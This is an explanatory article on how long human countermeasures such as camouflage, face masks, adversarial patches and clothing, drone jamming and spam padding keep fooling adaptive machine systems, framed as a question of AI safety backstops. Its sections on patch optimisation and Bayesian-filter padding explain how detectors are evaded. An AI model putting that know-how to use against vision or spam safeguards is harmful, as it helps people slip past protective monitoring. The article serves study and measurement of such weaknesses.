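# How long human countermeasures work against adaptive AI systems

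## What counts as a human countermeasure, and how is its lifetime measured?

People get around automated systems with tricks that are often simple. Senders of junk email misspell "Viagra" so that a filter misses the word, game players steer a program into positions it handles badly, and US Marines have got past a camera system by hiding under a cardboard box. Many such tricks stop working once engineers collect examples of them and update the system, which can take hours or years. How long a trick works matters to spammers and banks. It also matters in AI safety, because it bears on whether people could count on outwitting a harmful AI system as a *safety backstop*, the last protection when other safeguards have failed.

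A *countermeasure* is something a person does to make an automated system fail at its task, such as wearing a disguise, changing the wording of a message or playing an unusual move. A dirty licence plate that confuses a camera counts only if the driver dirtied it for that purpose. A countermeasure that reliably triggers a specific weakness is an *exploit*.

An *adaptive system* is one that improves from new examples. Some learn by themselves while in use. Others depend on engineers for *retraining*, which updates the system on new data, including examples of the countermeasure that beat it. In *adversarial training*, engineers attack the system themselves and retrain it on the results so that it learns to withstand such attacks, without waiting for outsiders to find the weakness.

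*Closing time* is the time from a countermeasure's first success to the point where it works hardly better than doing nothing. The baseline is doing nothing, rather than zero successes, because no system is perfect. If a filter lets through 2% of ordinary junk mail and 60% of junk mail with misspelt words, the gap has closed when the second figure falls to about 2%. In a game, the baseline is how often the same player beats the program with normal moves.

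### Trick, family and contest

Suppose a car park reads licence plates by camera and bills the registered owner. A driver finds that a strip of black tape turns a 3 into an 8. Wrong bills go out, owners complain, and nine days later the operator has retrained the software on photographs of taped plates. Drivers switch to white tape, then mud, then a reflective spray, and each works for a week or two because the software checks only the characters on the plate. After a year the operator starts comparing the car's make and colour with the registration record as well, and from then on altering the plate hardly helps, whatever the material. But drivers have a reason to look for new methods as long as parking costs money, and they start slipping under the barrier close behind another car.

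The black tape is a *trick*, meaning one specific countermeasure, and it lasted nine days. Altering the plate is a *family*, meaning all countermeasures that use the same weakness, and it lasted a year. The struggle between drivers and the car park is the *contest*, and it shows no sign of ending. Much disagreement about how fast machines catch up comes from confusing these levels. "The system learned it within days" usually refers to a trick and "people always find a way" to a contest, so both can be true of the same car park.

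### Who guards and who evades

In the car park, the machine guards and people try to get past it. In other contests, people guard and the machine tries to get past them, or neither side guards anything.

| Contest | The machine | The people | Who does the adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine vision | Guards: detects or identifies people and objects | Evade, by disguise or camouflage | Engineers retrain the detector; people change the disguise |
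| Spam filtering | Guards the inbox | Evade, by changing wording, format or sending route | Engineers and the filter's own learning from user reports; spammers |
| Fraud detection | Guards accounts and payments | Evade, by making theft look like normal use | Engineers and analysts; fraudsters |
| Cheat detection in online games | Guards fair play | Evade, by hiding cheats and bots | The game company's engineers; cheat makers |
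| CAPTCHAs | Tries to pass the test | Set the test | Builders of solving programs; designers of new tests |
| Game-playing programs | Opponent | Opponent | Developers, or the program by training on games; players who study it |

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to keep automated programs out. Here the countermeasure is the defence, so the site benefits from a long closing time. The gap has closed when a site with the puzzle admits nearly as many bots as a site without one. In games, a program may be *superhuman*, meaning stronger than the best people in ordinary play, and still have weaknesses that a much weaker player can exploit, so its general strength does not show when any particular gap closed.

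### The adversarial cycle

In *Facebook Immune System*, the company's engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011) described the software that checked every action on the site, about 25 billion a day in March 2011, for signs of spam, fraud and phishing (luring people to a fake page to steal their passwords). They divided the contest between attackers and defenders into four phases.

The cycle begins with the Attack phase, when the attacker is sending messages and the defenders have not yet noticed. Only the attacker's own resources and the site's general limits on sending restrict the volume. The first detection starts the next phase, which the engineers called Detect. The name is a little misleading, because defenders spend this phase preparing a response. They train a model or extend a list of known bad addresses, then load the result onto the machines that classify messages. The attack continues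 in the meantime, which is why Stein and colleagues put both phases under the attacker's control.

The Defence phase begins when the response makes the attack ineffective. The attacker may take some time to notice. When they do, they enter the Mutate phase and look for a variation that gets through. The next Attack phase begins when they find one. The defender controls Defence and Mutate.

The defender wants Attack and Detect to be short and Defence and Mutate to be long, and the attacker wants the opposite. Better user reports and detection of unusual patterns shorten Attack, and building and loading models faster shortens Detect. To lengthen Defence, Facebook hid its response by letting suspected phishers still see their own messages on the site while the intended victims could not. To lengthen Mutate, the engineers based their classifiers on the features that cost an attacker the most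 to change. Internet addresses were a better choice than wording, which anybody can change for free.

An undated example in the paper shows why that last choice matters. Phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts, and a filter on text and volume caught them easily. The phishers then inserted punctuation, formatting tags and images, and varied the channels they used. Facebook responded by using users' spam reports, oddities in the disguised text and the internet addresses behind the messages, which forced the attackers to hire networks of hijacked computers. In the terms above, each respelling was a trick, disguised text was the family, and the switch to addresses did to that family what the car-make check did to taped plates. The contest continued, and Stein and colleagues wrote that similar attacks happened all the time.

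The paper also follows a single phishing attack hour by hour. The attack began from a small set of accounts. Some recipients gave up their passwords, the attacker used their accounts to send more messages, and within a couple of hours the volume was growing exponentially. The system detected the attack in hour 8 and responded at once. It then improved the response, returning stolen accounts to their owners, and the volume fell as the attacker ran out of accounts.

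Eight hours is the time to detection, so the closing time was somewhat longer. The figure also comes from a single attack, which the defenders chose as an illustration, and part of the decline came from taking the accounts back, which didn't require better recognition of the messages. Whole campaigns lasted much longer. In *Protecting the Graph*, a talk given the following month, Stein (2011) dated one malware campaign from September 2008 to March 2011 and described it as extremely adaptive.

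### What closing time consists of

In Facebook's scheme, a trick's closing time is the combined length of the Attack and Detect phases. The Defence and Mutate phases make up the pause before the next trick, and the ratio of closing time to pause determines what share of the time some trick is working. Closing time consists of the time taken to notice the failure, collect examples of it, retrain, and deploy the new version.

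Noticing depends on the *feedback delay*, the time before a system's operators learn that one of its decisions was wrong. Facebook had an advantage because its users constantly supplied corrections, explicitly by marking messages as spam and implicitly by deleting posts or refusing friend requests. Those corrections also served as training examples for the next model, so noticing and collecting largely happened together. Both can take far longer without such feedback.

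*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed a year of phishing against a large financial company and counted 4.8 million visits by victims. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Detection came nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings peaked seven hours after that. Nearly 38% of the victims' visits came after detection, so faster detection alone would still have allowed a good part of the damage.

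The Facebook paper gives more detail on retraining and deployment. Adding a new kind of evidence once required engineers to write, review and test code, then push it to thousands of machines. They replaced this process with a small programming language whose expressions the running system could load without a restart. Simple counts, such as how often a web address had appeared in the past hour, then updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds, more complex summaries within 5 to 10 seconds, and anything that needed a full day's data within a day. These are delays in the data that a classifier sees, and a new model takes additional time. The engineers accepted less accurate models in exchange for speed. They judged it better to wrongly flag 2% today, when an attack has affected 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it has reached 100,000.

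People and software shared this work. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, a team of 30 oversaw the system, which could still learn in real time and act without asking a supervisor. "The machine adapted" therefore often means that software handled the variations while engineers dealt with unexpected cases.

### Why lifetimes are hard to measure

A trick's first success is seldom recorded. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour, but a site entered their data only after somebody had reported it, so the measured lifespans leave out any time before the report. Oest and colleagues avoided this problem by logging the images that fake pages loaded from the real company's servers, which revealed victims' visits before anyone had reported the pages. However, they could see only attacks on one company, and only when the fake pages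 used that company's material.

Averages are also misleading when a minority of sites lasts much longer than the rest. The sites that Lee and colleagues tracked stayed up for 54 hours on average, but half were gone within five and a half hours. The median better describes the typical case when lifetimes are this skewed, but the typical case may not be the one that matters. In the data of Oest and colleagues, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and some of the successful campaigns stayed online for as long as nine months.

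Then there is the question of which tricks anybody hears about. The famous ones are famous because they worked, often to the embarrassment of a large organisation. Tricks that failed on the first try leave no story behind, and their absence makes countermeasures look more durable than they are. Tricks that still work and that their users keep quiet about push the other way. Long life also raises the odds of getting into a record at all: the phishing sites that Google's blocklist caught had lasted 56 hours on average, against 36 for those it missed. (These averages do not fit with the overall mean of 54 hours, which should come out near 40, so the direction of the difference is safer than its size.)

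Some gaps are still open, and their lifetimes so far are only lower bounds. Statisticians call such cases censored. As Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain for cancer studies, the time on record for a censored case understates the true time to the event. Take five invented tricks, of which three closed after one, two and three months while two are still working after 12 and 30. The average of the closed ones is two months, a figure that ignores the two most durable tricks in the set. The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, updates the surviving share at each closing:

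share surviving after = share surviving before × (1 − number closing ÷ number still open just before)

With five tricks, the share still working falls to 4/5, then to 4/5 × 3/4 = 60%, then to 60% × 2/3 = 40%. The median lifetime is three months, and 40% of the tricks last longer, though nobody yet knows how much longer.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, applied the method to software exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw unknown to the program's maker. They could analyse 127 of the 207 exploits in their collection, which covered 2002 to 2016. The median life before outsiders discovered and disclosed the flaw was 5.07 years. Their estimate of the mean, 6.9 years, assumes that the rate of discovery stayed constant beyond the end of their data. The method carries over to adaptive systems, but the numbers do not, because the flaws were in ordinary software of an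 earlier period.

The same collection held 21 flaws that routine code rewrites had removed from newer versions without anyone publicly identifying them as security problems. They could still be exploited in older versions. This is the most awkward measurement problem, because a trick can disappear without anyone learning to stop it, and it can fail in the newest version while most people still run the old one.

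People also drop tricks that would still have worked, so how often people use a trick is evidently a poor guide to whether it works. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran 2.2 million junk emails through six dated releases of the filter SpamAssassin. Disguises built from web-page formatting declined slowly, which they attribute to detection by filters. But the decline began at the end of 2003, some months before the first of these releases with a rule against the disguises, so either other filters detected them earlier or spammers had other reasons to stop using them. By contrast, the share of junk mail with illegal characters in the subject line rose from about 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin began to detect them in 2003.

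The number of tricks counted as "dead" also depends on the rule for calling a trick dead. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated a 2006 study by Pu and Webb, but had to write their own rule because Pu and Webb had not published an exact one. Irwin and Friedman classed 31% of techniques as persisting despite the filters, compared with 13% in the earlier study. The two studies used different mail and probably different filter versions, so the rule explains only part of the difference.

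Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug for unrelated reasons. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* explains that, in a study of side effects, a patient who stops because of pregnancy can count as censored from that day. Similarly, a trick that people abandoned after four months lasted at least four months against the machine. Clark and colleagues note that censoring requires patients who drop out to be as likely to have the event later as those who stay. Spammers and cheats violate this condition whenever they abandon a trick because it has begun to fail.

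A direct test is to replay the old trick against the current system, as Guerra and colleagues did with their six releases. This can also show when an old trick starts working again. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the junk mail from 2006 but less than 30% of the junk mail from 2007, as spammers changed tactics. Its share rose again in 2010, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had returned to an old tactic because the newer release caught it less well.

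## How long do disguise and camouflage fool machine vision?

Marines got past a camera under a cardboard box in a test by DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. Its Squad X programme was developing a system to warn an infantry squad of people approaching through a city. Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, tells the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the main details.

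A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply it with training data. In a game on the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected. The system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more crept up under a cardboard box, giggling loudly enough for the testers to hear. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

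The system failed because its inputs on the seventh day differed from its training data. It had learned what a walking person looks like and very little else. Phil Root, a deputy director at DARPA, told Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, while a walking person looks different from a standing one. Scharre uses the technical term *distributional shift*, which means that a system trained on one kind of data has to interpret another.

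The somersaults, the box and the tree all exploited the narrow range of what the system saw in those six days of training. Adding a day of somersaulting footage might have stopped that trick but not the other two. The published account mentions no retest, so we know the tricks worked at first but not how long they would have kept working. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do by 2023.

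### Face masks

Face recognition provides much better dates. In early 2020, a large part of the world's population began covering the lower half of the face within a few weeks. The masks were not strictly countermeasures, because people wore them for their health, but they had the same effect on the software as a disguise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already testing that software regularly.

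NIST's test concerns verification, in which an algorithm compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (July 2020) tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. The researchers drew masks digitally onto border-crossing photographs and had the algorithms compare them with unmasked photographs from immigration applications. Each algorithm was set to accept no more than one impostor in 100,000. Without masks, the best algorithms failed to recognise about 0.3% of people. With the largest masks, which hid around 70% of the face, the best failed on about 5%. Some algorithms that had done well on bare faces failed on 20% to 50%.

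Four months later, at the end of November, the same team published *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020), with test results for 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. The median failure rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than before the pandemic, and some developers had cut theirs by as much as a factor of ten. In a talk that October, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, the team gave an example in which the rate fell from 43% before March to 5% in July.

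The best algorithms improved much less. In the November report they failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, but the October slides include an algorithm from before mid-March that already failed on only 2.4% of faces with a mid-sized mask. Most of the progress in 2020 therefore came from weaker developers catching up with rivals whose software already happened to work on masked faces. Many developers still had not caught up, and some new algorithms that were good on bare faces failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones.

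A US Department of Homeland Security test with real masks found a similar spread. In 2020, the department tried combinations of cameras and matching software on 582 volunteers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. The median combination identified about 77% of people wearing masks, and the best identified 96%.

By the end of 2023, the best software had nearly closed the gap between masked and unmasked faces. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary of NIST's running results by a company that competes in the test, lists the lowest failure rates on 20 December 2023 as 0.60% with masks and 0.13% without. Both were measured with the software set to accept only one impostor in a million, a limit ten times stricter than in 2020. A mask still made failure between four and five times as likely, but it would have prevented a match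 only about once in 170 attempts. If that counts as hardly better than doing nothing, the gap took at most three years and nine months to close, counting from March 2020.

That figure applies to the best software and to people who look into the camera. Someone who avoids the camera, or who adds a hat and dark glasses, is harder to identify, and NIST's mask tests did not cover these cases. Ordinary software may also be much less accurate. In *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (2026), models trained for masks scored between about 80% and 90% on 100,000 masked pairs, and did significantly better than general-purpose models. The test differs from NIST's, so the scores don't imply that accuracy has fallen since 2023, but they do suggest that a mask can still work against a system that doesn't use a model trained for masks.

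Also, nobody redesigned the masks to keep hindering the software as it improved, whereas a person in disguise would have had every reason to adapt.

### Printed patterns that hide people

An *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern that a computer has optimised to make a detector miss or mislabel whatever carries it. In an interview published as CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek gave the example of a sticker that makes a system mistake a tank for a school bus. Unlike a cardboard box, a patch leaves its wearer in full view, so a human guard would still see a person and notice nothing unusual except the pattern on their shirt.

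Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé made the first printable patch that hid people from detectors in 2019, and later work mostly follows their method. It begins with a pattern and a collection of photographs of people. Software pastes the pattern onto each person and runs the detector, which draws boxes around possible people and gives each box a confidence score. The software then calculates how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the highest score, changes the pixels in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process many times. In simplified form, it looks for the pattern P that minimises

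average of the highest "person" score with P pasted on + a × roughness of P + b × unprintable colours in P

where a and b set how much the last two terms count. The average covers many photographs and many random rotations, positions and lighting conditions, because a pattern that works from only one angle is of little use on a moving body. The roughness term keeps the pattern smooth, and the last term keeps it within the colours that a printer can produce.

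The procedure uses a particular detector's scores, so the pattern may fail against a different detector. It may also fail when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), two older kinds of patch, inserted digitally, cut the average confidence of the detector YOLOv3 from 0.96 to 0.55. When the patches were printed and placed in a real scene, the average confidence was 0.88.

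Results on transfer to other detectors vary widely, apparently depending on whether the designers aimed for transfer. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) covers patches made for a different task, image classification, and applied to detectors without adjustment. The patches lowered the accuracy score of YOLO-v11, a recent detector, only from 45.7 to 41.5. With added image noise, the score fell to 25.5, but the paper lists no result for noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of the drop.

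Patterns designed to transfer between detectors do much better. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches trained on YOLO-family detectors also worked on Faster R-CNN, which has a different design, and vice versa. They also worked across successive versions of the same detector. Those tests used existing images. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) tested specially made clothes in 200 filmed clips, with success rates of roughly 60% to 86%. It also reports that some earlier patterns stopped working once the detector's internal components changed.

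The most recent comparison, *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, August 2026), tested a camouflage texture for shirt and trousers made of small tiles. The ten detectors in the test ranged from mid-2010s designs to YOLO26, released this year. The texture fooled the detectors in 86.2% of cases on average, against 12.6% for the 2019 patch method. The test included many viewpoints, and a patch on the chest is hard to see from the side, so the older method's low score doesn't prove that detectors learned to resist it. The 86.2% comes from computer-rendered people, but Wang and colleagues also had the clothes made and tested them in the real world.

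Defences against patches have struggled with whole outfits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, first tested a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the detector. It worked against patches of the usual size, but no longer helped when they made the patch one and a half times as long on each side and optimised it against the defended detector. They then printed one set of clothes and filmed two actors turning in circles. The undefended detector missed the wearer in 96% of the images, and nine defended versions each missed the wearer in more than 64%.

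The researchers had optimised the clothes against a group of defended detectors, so the result shows that one outfit can beat many known defences, which is easier than beating an unknown one. One of the nine defences was adversarial training, but it used faint noise spread over the image. Zhang and colleagues knew of no adversarial training designed to protect detectors from printed patterns. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark of 11 patch defences, left clothing for future work.

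A per-image success rate overstates how well the clothes would hide someone from a camera that keeps filming. If the detector misses the wearer in 65% of images and the images are independent, the wearer has about a 1% chance (0.65¹⁰) of going undetected in ten in a row. With a 96% miss rate, the chance is 66%. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so the true chances are higher, but one clear detection may be enough to raise an alarm. Distance also matters. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a patch on a sheet of A4 paper while a car drove towards them. A small detector, YOLO v4-tiny, failed to detect the pedestrian for more than two seconds, but only when the car was within four metres.

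An individual pattern can thus stop working as soon as the detector changes, while new patterns of the same kind have kept fooling detectors for at least seven years. But hardly anyone in these experiments was trying to fix the weakness permanently. Researchers mostly attack standard detectors trained for accuracy on ordinary photographs. General progress in detection has not removed the weakness. These studies did not test how long an operator would need to remove it by collecting pictures of the clothes and retraining on them every week.

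### Tyres, decoys and jamming in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have urgent reasons to close gaps, and both have reasons to exaggerate their successes. In September 2023 satellite images showed car tyres laid over the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at the Engels air base. A NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably meant to protect against drones, and that their effect was unknown. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for image-recognition software to tell that the object is a plane.

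Moore's explanation fits the Squad X result, since a model trained on clean aircraft may never have seen one covered in tyres. But it only explains how the tyres could work, and neither statement came with figures on how often weapons missed aircraft with tyres compared with aircraft without them. When Ukrainian drones struck several Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, Ukrainian footage showed tyres on some of the bombers. Those strikes don't show whether tyres fool machine vision, because human pilots guided the drones by video, and a pilot can recognise a bomber under tyres. The tyres therefore have no confirmed first success from which to measure a closing time.

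The evidence for decoys is somewhat better, but it mainly shows that they can fool people, not machine vision. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, according to Ukrainian officials. If the count is right, the decoys worked, but it was people who chose to fire, after a drone had filmed the supposed launcher.

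Jamming is the clearest example of a countermeasure and the response to it. Most small attack drones need a radio link to their pilot, and a jammer near the target breaks that link during the final approach. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause. Engineers responded with software that lets the pilot mark a target on the video image before the link breaks. The drone then follows the target with its own camera, without radio. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this software raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her figures are field estimates, not results from a controlled comparison, and targets, pilots and weather all vary. Other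 drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable.

People quote very short cycle lengths from this war. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that a new weapon has about two weeks at peak effectiveness before countermeasures appear. His example was Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite signals, whose hit rate fell from 70% to 6% within six weeks as Russian jamming adapted. These numbers measure how quickly people find a countermeasure, not how long it keeps working. Drone jamming kept working for much longer. It was already doing heavy damage in 2023, and drones that guide themselves at the end of their flight were still spreading in 2025.

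### Can learning restore what concealment removes?

A somersaulting Marine is fully visible, so a better-trained system could recognise him from the same images. The two Marines under the box are hidden, and if an empty box and an occupied one produce the same image, no amount of training will let a detector tell them apart from that image. Physical concealment should therefore last far longer than a misleading pattern, because it removes information instead of exploiting a mistake in how the system uses it.

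Generative AI has so far been unreliable at reconstructing masked faces. After a masked US immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, social-media users had the chatbot Grok "remove" the mask from a picture, and people then misidentified the agent as a newspaper publisher. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) tested such reconstructions on photographs of 91 US senators in real masks. ChatGPT and Gemini filled in the hidden part of each face, and face-recognition software compared the result with the senator's official portrait. When the software was set to allow one false match in a hundred, 8.1% of the reconstructed faces failed to match, and at one in a million, 52.3% failed. ChatGPT's reconstructions of the same senator also varied, with similarity scores over 100 attempts ranging from 0.29 to 0.54 on a scale where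 1 is a perfect match.

Yet at that same limit of one in a million, the best algorithm in NIST's test failed on only 0.60% of masked faces. The two numbers aren't exactly comparable, because the photographs and the software differ, but the gap between them is very large. Software that matches masked faces doesn't have to generate a mouth. Ngan and colleagues described one possible design, in which the software first detects the mask and then compares only the region around the eyes. This works only if there is a reference photograph to compare the eyes with, which isn't the case for an unknown person like the one in Minnesota.

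Concealment is seldom complete outside the laboratory either. Software could learn from video that a cardboard box moving across open ground is suspicious. The testers could also hear the Marines giggling, so a microphone would have picked up evidence that the camera missed. Similarly, no software could recover the radio signal that drones lost to jamming in Ukraine, so engineers used the drones' cameras instead.

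A second sensor helps less when the person hiding has prepared for it. People usually suggest adding a thermal camera to counter printed clothing, because coloured ink doesn't hide body heat. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing designed to fool detectors that combine visible and thermal images. A single pattern also fooled combined detectors it wasn't designed for, and it still succeeded at least 70% of the time against each of eight defences, including adversarial training. The wearer does have to fool both sensors at once, and adding radar or sound sensors would make that harder.

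How long concealment works therefore depends a good deal on which sensors the operator has already installed. If other sensors are running and their recordings are available, engineers can retrain the system to use those sensors about as quickly as they could train it to recognize a new disguise. If the camera is the only sensor, the box keeps working at each site until someone buys, installs and connects new hardware there.

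## How long does a trick get past a spam filter?

A spammer can't hide a sales pitch as completely as a cardboard box hides a Marine from a camera, because the recipient has to be able to read it, and software can in principle read whatever a person can. Spam filters also get feedback quickly because users report junk mail soon after they see it, whereas a bank may learn of a fraud only weeks later, when a customer disputes the charge. Filters should therefore catch up fast, and they often have with single tricks. The tricks with the best-documented dates lasted a few months at most. Whole families of tricks lasted one to three years, and some came back after filters had stopped checking for them.

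### How padding beats a Bayesian filter

A *Bayesian filter* estimates the probability that a message is spam from the words in it. It learns from messages that people have already sorted into spam and normal mail, by counting how often each word appears in the two piles. Suppose "pills" is 20 times likelier to appear in spam than in normal mail, and "discount" is 10 times likelier. Starting from even odds, the filter multiplies:

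1 × 20 × 10 = 200 to 1, or a probability of 200/201 = 99.5% that the message is spam

Multiplying treats the words as independent of one another, which they aren't, but the method works well in practice.

Now the spammer leaves the pitch alone and adds six innocent words, each three times likelier in normal mail than in spam. Each of them divides the odds by three:

200 ÷ 3⁶ = 200 ÷ 729 ≈ 0.27 to 1, or about 22%

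The message gets through. But suppose each padding word appeared in 3% of normal mail and 1% of spam when the filter learned its ratios. Once 2% of spam carries the padding, each word appears in about 3% of spam too. After retraining, each word's ratio is 1, so the padding no longer affects the score, and the message's score returns to 99.5%. The trick stops working because spammers use it, provided somebody reports the messages.

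If spammers keep using the padding, its words become evidence of spam. When 8% of all spam contains the padding, each word is about three times as likely to appear in spam as in normal mail, and a genuine message that happened to contain all six would start with odds of roughly 700 to 1 against it. Brunton (2013), in *Spam*, a history of junk email, compares this to taking words hostage. Deleting a padded message without reporting it trains the filter to accept such messages, while reporting it makes the filter slightly more likely to block real mail.

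Spammers first padded their messages with random dictionary words, which failed because most words are rare in both spam and legitimate mail and so have ratios near 1. To get ordinary prose, their programs began cutting up books available online. Brunton traced one 45-word message to four sources: a Conan Doyle adventure, a Sinclair Lewis novel, a Scottish fairy tale and a translated Malay epic. Neal Stephenson, whose novel *Cryptonomicon* turned up in spam for years, remarked that filters might learn to block his writing.

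Padding also works less well against a personal filter. Paul Graham, a programmer who popularised Bayesian filtering, trained his on his own mail, where mentioning the programming language Lisp almost guaranteed that a message would get through. A spammer couldn't guess such words for millions of strangers. Graham reported that his filter wrongly flagged only 0.03% of genuine messages, but he maintained it with unusual care. A filter for a whole organisation has to be more lenient, because it pools many people's vocabularies and many of its users never correct its mistakes.

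### How long techniques stay in use

The free filter SpamAssassin combines a Bayesian component with several hundred rules. Each rule looks for one trick, such as a set of misspellings of "Viagra", and adds points to any message that uses it. SpamAssassin normally marks a message as spam when it reaches five points. Researchers have run these rules over archives of old spam to see when spammers started and stopped using each trick.

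In 2006, Pu and Webb used 495 rules to track spam techniques across three years of spam, about 39,000 messages a month. Irwin and Friedman report that the study found 48% of the techniques died out, 13% persisted although the filter detected them, and the other 39% followed no clear pattern.

Irwin and Friedman's own study, from 2008, used 169,274 messages from July 2003 to August 2007. They first set aside techniques whose share of the mail jumped about from month to month. Each remaining technique got a score:

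score = sum over all months of (points for the month) ÷ (position counted back from the end)²

Months are numbered backwards, with the last month in position 1. A month scores 10 points if the technique appeared in more than 10% and at most 80% of messages, 5 if it appeared in a smaller share, and 1 if it appeared in a larger one. A month without the technique scores minus 10, or minus 1,000 if it is the last month. Techniques with a positive total count as persisting and the others as having died out. By this definition, 51% died out, 31% persisted and 18% were irregular.

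The squared divisor gives the final months nearly all the weight. A technique that appeared only in the last two months would count as persisting, while one that spammers used steadily for four years but not in the last month would count as extinct. An average month has about 3,400 messages, so a technique used in one of every 3,400 has a better than one-in-three chance of being missing from that month by luck. The mix of mail also changed. The early messages came from one personal mail server, but from January 2006 the collection also included mail to about 3,000 school users, which had already got past another set of blocks.

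Both studies nevertheless found that about half of the techniques died out, which is somewhat reassuring because they used different mail and partly different rules. But neither study shows when a technique stopped working or why spammers dropped it. Fawcett (2003) pointed out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that spam also changes with what spammers are selling. A misspelt drug name may disappear because the drug is no longer worth advertising.

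Guerra and colleagues ran six releases of the spam filter SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on spam from 1998 to 2010. Most spam techniques became rarer once a release detected them. The steepest declines were mostly in features that spammers can easily change. The share of spam with faulty imitations of Microsoft Outlook's message identification codes fell from 23% to 1%, and the share with subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%.

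Five of the ten techniques listed as persisting concern how the sending computer introduces itself to the receiving one. These signs often suggest a hijacked home computer, which is harder for a spammer to disguise than a subject line. Facebook's engineers similarly built their classifiers on the features that were hardest for attackers to change. Spammers may keep using such a technique because they have no alternative, even while filters stop most of the messages.

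Guerra and colleagues also grouped the messages by which releases caught them. The table shows the percentage of each group that each release detected.

| Group of messages | Share of all spam | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam, probably with little disguise | 41% | 57 | 79 | 83 | 88 | 98 | 97 |
| Dominant from about 2004 | 36% | 7 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 100 | 99 |
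| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 18 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Common mainly before 2002 | 11% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 33 | 0 |

The filter version released in June 2005 missed most of the spam that had become dominant around 2004, but the January 2007 version caught practically all of it. The filter thus took two to three years to catch up with that spam. It took about two years to catch up with the next type, which began to grow in 2007.

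These times probably overestimate how long the spam reached inboxes. The researchers switched off SpamAssassin's blocklists of known senders, which a working filter would have used, because they could not reconstruct what the lists had contained years earlier. SpamAssassin's developers also made large changes to the rules only in major releases, the last two of which were 29 months apart, whereas a commercial service can send out new rules every day.

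In the bottom row, the 2007 release still caught a third of the spam that had been common before 2002, but the 2009 release caught almost none. The developers had removed 253 of the previous 636 rules for the 2009 release, presumably including some for tricks that had become rare. Guerra and colleagues noticed a slight rise in this older kind of spam in the most recent years of their data.

The developers discarded the earliest rules fastest. Of the 655 in the October 2002 release, 347 were gone nine months later. But the rules from that release kept matching new spam for longer than rules introduced in later releases, probably because some old tactics persisted. A good deal of spam seems to have hardly changed, judging by the 41% in the top row. Guerra and colleagues cite Sullivan, who analyzed 2,500 messages and concluded in 2004 that rapid change in spam was a myth.

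### Image spam

Image spam puts the sales pitch in a picture, where a filter that reads only text can't find it. It was the first entry in an online catalogue of spammers' methods that John Graham-Cumming, a filtering specialist, began in January 2003. Early versions fetched the picture from a website. When mail programs began to block remote pictures by default, spammers attached the picture to the message instead.

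For two years, few spammers sent image spam. According to IronPort, a mail-security company, it made up 1% of all spam in June 2005. By June 2006 its share had reached 12% according to Internet News' *Image-based Spam on the Rise* (2006), or 16% according to Graham-Cumming's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006), which also cites IronPort. Help Net Security's *Spam statistics* reports that the security company Symantec recorded a peak of 52% in January 2007.

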